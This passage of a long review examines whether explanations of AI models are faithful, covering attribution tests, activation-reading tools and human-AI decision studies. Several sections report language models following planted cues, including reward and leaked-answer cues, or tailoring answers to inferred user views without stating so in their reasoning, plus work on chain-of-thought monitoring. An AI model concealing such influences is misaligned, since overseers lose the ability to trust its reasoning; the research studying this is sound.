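They propose choosing a specific question first, then testing it directly by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can shift the output by at least 1%, and that the output can't change faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something like this by hand when they pasted the horse tag onto a picture of a car.

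### Replies and recent tests

The theorem doesn't contradict Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP. Their three properties concern how to divide an output fairly among features, not what happens when a feature changes. Reading SHAP's scores as the effects of changing features is a mistake, but an understandable one, because the scores look like effects.

Shanklin and colleagues defend faithfulness more broadly, arguing that conflicting tests don't show the idea is hopeless. The general requirement leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the purpose of the explanation should settle these choices. This is persuasive, but it means that a method can be called faithful only for a stated purpose. Some tests also can't distinguish between certain methods. For example, one test listed in *Local Additive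 Feature Attribution* checks whether the contributions add up to the change in output. It penalises methods that aren't complete, but all complete methods pass automatically, including SHAP and integrated gradients.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied a more demanding test to a language model. It compared attributions for 116 dictionary features with the effects of changing each feature's strength inside the model. SHAP and integrated gradients gave some indication of which features had large effects, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but no reliable indication of the direction of those effects. The plain weights of a linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

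No method has done well on all of these tests, and no study ran every method through them:

| Method | Randomised weights | Effect of changing one input feature | Effect of changing a dictionary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Passed | Better than guessing on some tables | – |
| LIME | – | Better than guessing on some tables | – |
| SHAP | A version for neural networks passed | Close to guessing | Weak on size, none on direction |
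| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Close to guessing | Weak on size, none on direction |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | – | – |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed, then passed with two-object pictures | – | – |

An attribution is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the input and running the model again. Many users skip this step. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 13 had run sanity checks. When asked about their main difficulties, 15 of the 34 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

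## Are language models' descriptions of other models true?

A written explanation can contain a dozen claims, so it is even harder to check than an attribution score. Most of the grades described so far also came from models closely related to the explainer. A second copy of GPT-4 graded GPT-4's neuron labels, and the reconstructor that grades a natural language autoencoder (NLA) was trained together with the verbaliser whose text it reads. Tests in which researchers know the answer from another source give better evidence.

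Prose written from attribution scores is the easiest kind to check, because a program can compare it with the scores and confirm that each contribution has the right sign and order. Prose that passes this check still repeats any errors in the scores, and ordinary wording can add new ones. For example, if the scores show that an applicant's income counted against her, the prose might say that a higher income would have helped her. That is a claim about what would happen if the input changed, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was close to guessing on such claims.

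### Labels for neurons and dictionary features

Jing Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treating each label as two claims. For the label "days of the week", the first claim is that the neuron is active whenever a text mentions a day and at no other time. The second is that the network uses the neuron's activation to tell which day it is, so replacing the activation for "Tuesday" with the one for "Friday" should make the network continue as if the text said "Friday". Errors on the first claim are either false positives (the text fits the label but the neuron is inactive) or false negatives (the neuron is active on text that the label leaves out). Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and the swaps had little or no effect.

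The failed swaps may reflect a problem with neurons more than with labels. A network can spread a concept over many neurons, so changing one has little effect. Dictionary features were meant to be better units, but they can have the same problem. Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Some features were far more active for one name than for the others, so a label such as "the name Mary" would accurately describe when one of them is active. Yet when Munigety switched off fifteen of these features at once, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the least effect on the output. This is one independent researcher's work on a very small model, and the features tested had no written labels.

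Descriptions of real neurons are hard to check because nobody knows the complete correct description of one. In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this problem with FIND, a benchmark of functions they built themselves. A function might follow one formula everywhere except in a short interval, or imitate a neuron that responds to a single topic. A language model acting as an agent chooses inputs, receives the outputs and writes a description. The agents often captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local exceptions, and they failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. An auditor may most need to know about such exceptions, for example if a loan model treats one postcode differently from all the others.

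### False statements about activations

NLAs produce whole paragraphs about a single activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read. In a separate test, the same language model received only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

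| Target model | Claims that the text contradicted or did not support | Correct continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

The middle column can't be read as a rate of falsehood, because a claim about what the target model expects next could be true without any support in the text so far. But many of the claims are plainly invented. One source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was giving someone's real name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". This fits what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude, where themes were more reliable than details. The same pattern explains how a description can be full of errors and still point to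 the right continuation.

The two groups disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. They then gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the noise. This lowered the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

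Rewarding true claims directly can also make descriptions less informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward claims that matched the text or its likely continuations and penalise those that didn't. Fifty extra rounds with this reward at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that was giving away Cornell gift cards, the ordinary natural language autoencoder invented details about Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but uninformative. The reward also didn't cover claims about the target model's inner state, because the judging model couldn't check them.

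The reconstructor doesn't help much in sorting true claims from false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy for judging a single claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and compares the reconstructor with a probe, which is a simple linear formula fitted afresh to the activations. A probe can't make up text, but it can answer only the question it was fitted for. In an experiment by Chalnev that Denamganaï cites, text from a similar tool could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but probes were better at classifying the same activations.

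### Editing a description and feeding it back

Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed the rhyme that Claude wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment that rules out a trivial explanation for this: the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the resulting change to the activation just made that word more likely.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its earlier instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation at the end of the line of code. This produced more odd answers than adding a random change of the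 same kind, and every answer was still a number. Since "penalty" doesn't name any number, this is good evidence that the activation contained something about the reward that influenced Claude's choice.

The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A successful edit also supports only the claim that was edited. Other claims in the same description may correspond to nothing in the model.

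### Reading the model or guessing from context

Even a correct answer is weak evidence that an explainer has detected anything about the model it describes, because an explainer with broad general knowledge can make good guesses about almost anything. For example, if a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, and an explainer is given the model's activations and asked why it refused, "Because it judged the request harmful" is a good guess whatever the activations contain. The explainer might also reconstruct the text from the activations, but the developer could have read that text directly.

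The most direct control gives the explainer the text but not the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks the activations added nothing to what the explainer could get from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their main tests. They use these tests only to compare one NLA with another. *Building Better Activation Oracles* advises choosing tasks that a good oracle should be able to solve but that are hard for a monitor given only the text.

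A second control swaps in a description of a similar text that gives a different answer to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic and the same words, but different answers to "Who lent the book?" Lek and colleagues asked a language model such questions and measured the probability it assigned to the right answer with each description. Early in NLA training, the matching description typically made the right answer two to three times as probable as the swapped one did. After a few hundred more updates, it made the right answer three to eleven times as probable. The descriptions therefore contained more than the general topic, although all of it could have come from the text.

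A third control uses a different model as the explainer. If general knowledge were enough, another model of similar or greater ability should label a model's dictionary features as well as the model itself does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained language models to label the features of Llama-3.1-8B and reports that success depended on privileged access, meaning the explainer shared the target model's internals. The comparison included a Llama model almost nine times the size of the target.

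Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model represents but can't or won't report. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They also asked it the same questions with NLA descriptions of its own activations in place of the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings. An NLA can therefore reveal something the model doesn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did far better than Qwen, so a developer with a strong model to read the text may not need the NLA for such questions.

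The hardest test is to identify why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a 31st with the square beside a wrong one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square. If it then answered correctly, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer, it would have made the mistake anyway. A language model then used an NLA description of the activation at the last square to try to tell which case it was.

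Performance on this task improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, despite more training and changes that improved most other results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, tested whether tools of this kind help predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. Several tools, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript alone. This is the most damaging result for NLAs as explanations, because users usually want to know what would have changed the answer.

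### When an oracle is wrong without any sign of it

Since activation oracles don't express doubt, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) looked for another sign that an answer may be wrong. The study used models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle received a model's activations from a prompt such as "Hint me" and had to name the word. There were 20 possible words and none appeared in the prompt, so an oracle without the activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

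They compared several measures of confidence on 6,000 questions for each of four oracles. AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Target model | Correct in free text | AUC of the number the oracle stated | AUC of agreement over 20 answers | Correct when choosing from the 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65% |
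| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55% |

The oracles' stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. In one example, an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

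The last column shows that the oracles had more information than their free-text answers contained. Most of their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which were excluded when only the 20 candidates were scored. But an auditor looking for an unknown fault has no list of candidates. Agreement can also be misleading, though this task can't reveal it, because an oracle might make the same wrong guess 20 times where the context suggests an obvious answer.

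Agreement can't help if an oracle has learned to leave something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) also used models with secret words. They expected an oracle trained on such a model's activations to become especially good at reading that model. On models that gave hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model with the same secret did so only 35% of the time.

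The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's activations could still pick out the word from five candidates far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from a group of middle layers made the right word more probable again. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" also missed "leaf" in a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", but it could still find "moon". The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the secret because the secret was present throughout training and never helped to answer a question.

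The experiment covered five words and one model with 8 billion parameters, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Still, it suggests that an auditor who suspects a model is hiding something should not rely only on an oracle trained on that model.

### What it costs to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply to such criticism by recommending NLA descriptions only as a quick source of hypotheses. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the answer to a sum as 491, although the researchers had rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers then used a separate method, tracing the calculation through dictionary features, and found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

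Some claims are harder to check than others. Anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text. Testing a suspected cause may take only one more response from the model. For example, when Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, researchers replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne". Claude still answered in Russian, so "vodka" wasn't the whole reason. Tracing a calculation takes a trained set of dictionary features and someone who can interpret the result. Usually only the developer can search the training data to check a claim about it.

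Reading the descriptions also takes a lot of work. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, so they have to choose which tokens to examine.

There is no direct way to check a claim about what the model believes. To test descriptions saying that Claude suspected it was being tested, the researchers varied how likely that suspicion should be. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each response. The descriptions mentioned a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, but in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results support using the descriptions to compare sets of responses, but they can't confirm any single description.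 On one evaluation, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than Claude openly wrote that it suspected one, apparently because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the 50 points missed the relevant passage.

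## Can a language model explain its own answers?

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will write a reason, but the answer is already fixed by then. Nothing guarantees that the reason matches the calculation that produced the answer.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so it is more likely to be a faithful explanation than one written afterward. A model that has written "36 eggs" while working out a price can use that number in later steps, which makes the text part of the calculation. But the text may leave out much of what the model computes between one word and the next. The answer may even be settled in the model's activations before the first word, in which case the chain of thought only justifies it.

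Training a language model to write helpful text doesn't ensure that its explanations are faithful, because human feedback rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are accurate accounts of how the model reached its answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, learn largely from rewards for correct final answers. Reasoning that omits a decisive influence on the answer can therefore receive as much reward as reasoning that includes it. Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

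### Planting a cue

Researchers can't observe the true cause of a model's answer, but they can add a cause of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different option. If the answer changes to that option, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, with cues such as an answer attributed to an authority or worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

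Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit such cues more often for reward, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

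Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. Five of the cues added text to the question:

| What the added text claimed | Answers that changed to the cued option | Reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
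| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate varied even more between models than between cues, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its rate poorly.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue 74.8% of the time here, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for an acknowledgement was looser. For the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second procedure, which counted any matching phrase as an acknowledgement, raised the rate for the professor cue from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models probably mentioned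 the professor nearly every time but often gave another reason for agreeing with him.

Some answers also change by chance. A sixth cue, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers in the same number of attempts. If about that many answers change regardless of the cue, more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row had nothing to do with the earlier conversation, and a faithful explanation of those cases would not have mentioned it.

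Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the cue came up in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the answer text about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the cue. But the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning regardless of its content.

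### Cues that arrive through a tool

An assistant that searches a user's email may pick up the user's opinions without the user stating them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on such cases. In one, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material such as Slack messages, and it arrives in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

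The researchers didn't count a mere mention of the preference. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it, and calculated

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference, and the decision to do so appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers are tailored to the preference with no mention of this in the reasoning.

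All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material. Unrecorded tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with user messages. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. The narrowing was not an improvement in four of the seven, because it came mostly from unrecorded tailoring becoming more common with user messages.

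Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read both the reasoning and the answer. Reading the reasoning helped only slightly, raising the AUC by at most 0.02 over using the conversation and the answer alone, with no detectable gain when the cue came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more, up to 0.027.

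### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability is the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs. If an explanation states the criteria that a model really uses, reading it should help a person predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model reads a patient's record, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer for another patient whose record differs in one or two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

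normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, so the explanation removed a third of the predictor's errors.

Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped on average. The gains ranged from 11% to 36.5% across models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Among the types of question, the average gain was smallest for moral dilemmas (6%) and largest for diabetes records (42.8%).

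To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer, such as Claude for GPT-5. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In the other four families, the model's own explanations helped more by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is consistent but small, since explanations from a model with access only to the question and the answer provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

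The averages also include some bad failures. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, explaining that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved into the men.

All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, before and after reading its explanation of a similar answer:

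| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With 700 predictions in each column, a two-point rise could easily be chance, or could come from participants considering each question a second time. Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

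Language models gained far more in the same study, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, though part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. Reasons that GPT-4 and two other models gave after answering helped them slightly more than chains of thought did. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report may therefore not carry over to human readers.

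### Why the tests can disagree

Suppose a language model decides 100 loan applications. It bases 90 decisions on income, but in the other ten it follows a branch manager's note recommending the opposite of the decision based on income. Its explanations mention only income. A reader who could predict 70 of the decisions without the explanations might predict 90 with them, a normalised gain of 67%. A planted-cue test using the manager's notes would give the same explanations a score of zero because they never mention the notes. Conversely, the explanation "I followed the manager's note" is true of one application but doesn't help anyone predict decisions on applications without a note.

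*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a cue doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, because that conclusion assumes a model's whole computation can be written out as a step-by-step story. This is a fair defence of an explanation that omits a minor influence. It is weaker when the cue changed the answer, as it did for an applicant who was refused because of the note.

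Another objection, from Mayne and colleagues, is that planted-cue tests stop working as models improve, because better models no longer follow the cues. They quote Anthropic's statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". But cues still work on many models. In Young's test, they changed 20% to 45% of answers on average, depending on the model.

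Simulatability is also limited as a test, because a false explanation can predict a model's behaviour well, as the income rule did for the network that relied on postcodes. Hong and Roth therefore don't claim that the explanations they tested are faithful. A self-explanation can give a rough idea of what a model will usually do, but it can't rule out that a particular factor influenced the model's answer.

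### Reasoning that the model can't do without

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, thinks the planted-cue results have made people too pessimistic. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) concludes that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that need memory or planning. If a task takes more steps than a model can manage in its activations alone, the model has to write some of them down, and an observer can read them.

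Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models by making some cues hard to use. A simple cue states the answer, while a complex one gives the answer only after some arithmetic. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families, using 60 questions that each model could usually answer correctly without a cue. The models often followed simple cues without disclosing it, and did so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option with no cue. With complex cues, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the cue generally wrote out the arithmetic.

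This fits the scratchpad argument, but Dhoot acknowledges that the models may instead have ignored the complex cues because they couldn't decode them, or may be less inclined to hide a cue when they have to reason about it.

A further experiment measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode a cue. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply long numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. Models that could have followed a cue silently usually wrote about it anyway, and undisclosed following never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task. The need for written reasoning therefore can't be the only reason models disclose cues. Dhoot warns that further training could eliminate disclosure that isn't necessary. Fewer tasks will presumably also require written reasoning as models improve.

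Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with previous models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Evidence that one model's reasoning is informative may therefore not hold for its successor.

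## Do explanations help people catch a wrong prediction?

Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, but barely better at predicting its next answer. A radiologist or loan officer instead sees the model's answer and has to decide whether it is right. An explanation is useful if it helps her decide better than she would with the prediction alone.

Researchers can easily make the wrong comparison here. If they compare doctors who see predictions and explanations with doctors who see neither, they mostly measure what the predictions are worth. Average accuracy can mislead as well, because it combines two things:

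user's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of the AI's predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions that the user accepts, and r is the share of wrong predictions that the user replaces with the right answer. Suppose the AI is right on 80 cases out of 100. With the prediction alone, a doctor accepts 70 of the 80 right predictions and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 80 cases right. With an explanation, she accepts 76 and corrects 6, so she gets 82 right. Her accuracy rises, but she misses 14 of the AI's mistakes instead of 10, which is a worse result if the hospital employed her to catch them.

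### Apartments, reviews and law questions

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested readable models on 3,800 people in experiments published in 2021. In the main task, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

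People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms.

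In the pneumonia case, a readable rule did help medical experts find a dangerous fault, but they were reviewing a whole model before anyone used it. The participants here were pricing one apartment after another.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, pointed out a flaw in earlier experiments that had found a benefit. The AI in those experiments was usually more accurate than the people, so even a meaningless explanation would have raised people's accuracy if it made them follow the AI more often. Bansal's team used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. AI help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations improved it no more than showing only the AI's prediction and stated confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept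 the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. The average covers many kinds of explanation, so a particular kind could still help. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before language models wrote many of the explanations that people see.

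### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations in two experiments on skin conditions. One of the team, Ghassemi, had argued against showing doctors explanations of individual predictions.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of help: the prediction with the model's confidence, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation.

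The researchers gave GPT-4V their classifier's diagnoses and asked it to explain them. Its explanations therefore didn't describe how the classifier had reached its answers, and when the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong diagnosis.

These were the changes in accuracy compared with no AI help, in percentage points:

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
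|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that he then gave the effects of written explanations as about 13% and about 21%, which match the preprint.

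The kinds of help that did more good when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The written explanation helped overall because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones five to one. Its average benefit was (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7.

With a less accurate AI, the result could change. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at every level of accuracy, the two would cancel out where

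4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.58. With an AI that was right less than 58% of the time, people would do worse with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

But by the same arithmetic, they would do even better with no AI at all. The bare prediction does harm when the AI's accuracy is below about 63%, and the written explanation does harm below about 61%. So if only average accuracy matters, these results don't count against written explanations of any AI worth consulting. The effects probably wouldn't stay constant either, since people who noticed an AI was often wrong might trust it less.

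The stronger objection is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Most of the improvement with AI help came from people recognising harmless moles, which saves them worry and an unnecessary appointment. If a fluent paragraph persuades someone to ignore a melanoma, the harm to that person may be much greater than those benefits.

People's overall accuracy didn't differ significantly across the four kinds of help. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), although each person saw only two wrong predictions.

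Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. Lay people followed a right prediction more readily when it came with text than with a heat map or similar photographs, and this advantage was more noticeable when the explanation was rated poor. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say the explanations rarely described signs of disease that were absent, but often described signs that were only partly present or hard to see. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to text that expressed doubt.

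### Physicians with a harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. Each physician looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. The full set of photographs covered 34 conditions, and the AI was correct about four times in five. Without AI help, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

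The bare prediction helped the physicians most and the written explanation helped them least, with a gap of 8.1 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". The physicians in this sample did, but the gap was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 in favour of the explanation.

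Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of help they had. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. This may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway can't become less accurate by following a wrong prediction. The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy had much less room to drop than that of the lay people, who were right about 70% of the time on their own.

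To check whether expertise mattered, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them. They defined these as people who were right only on cases where the AI was right. But that definition also covers a student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and types a different wrong one, so less knowledgeable people will meet it more often even if they never defer to the AI. The same problem affects another finding, that deferential people had been less accurate without help. A better measure would be how often a participant's wrong answer matched the AI's.

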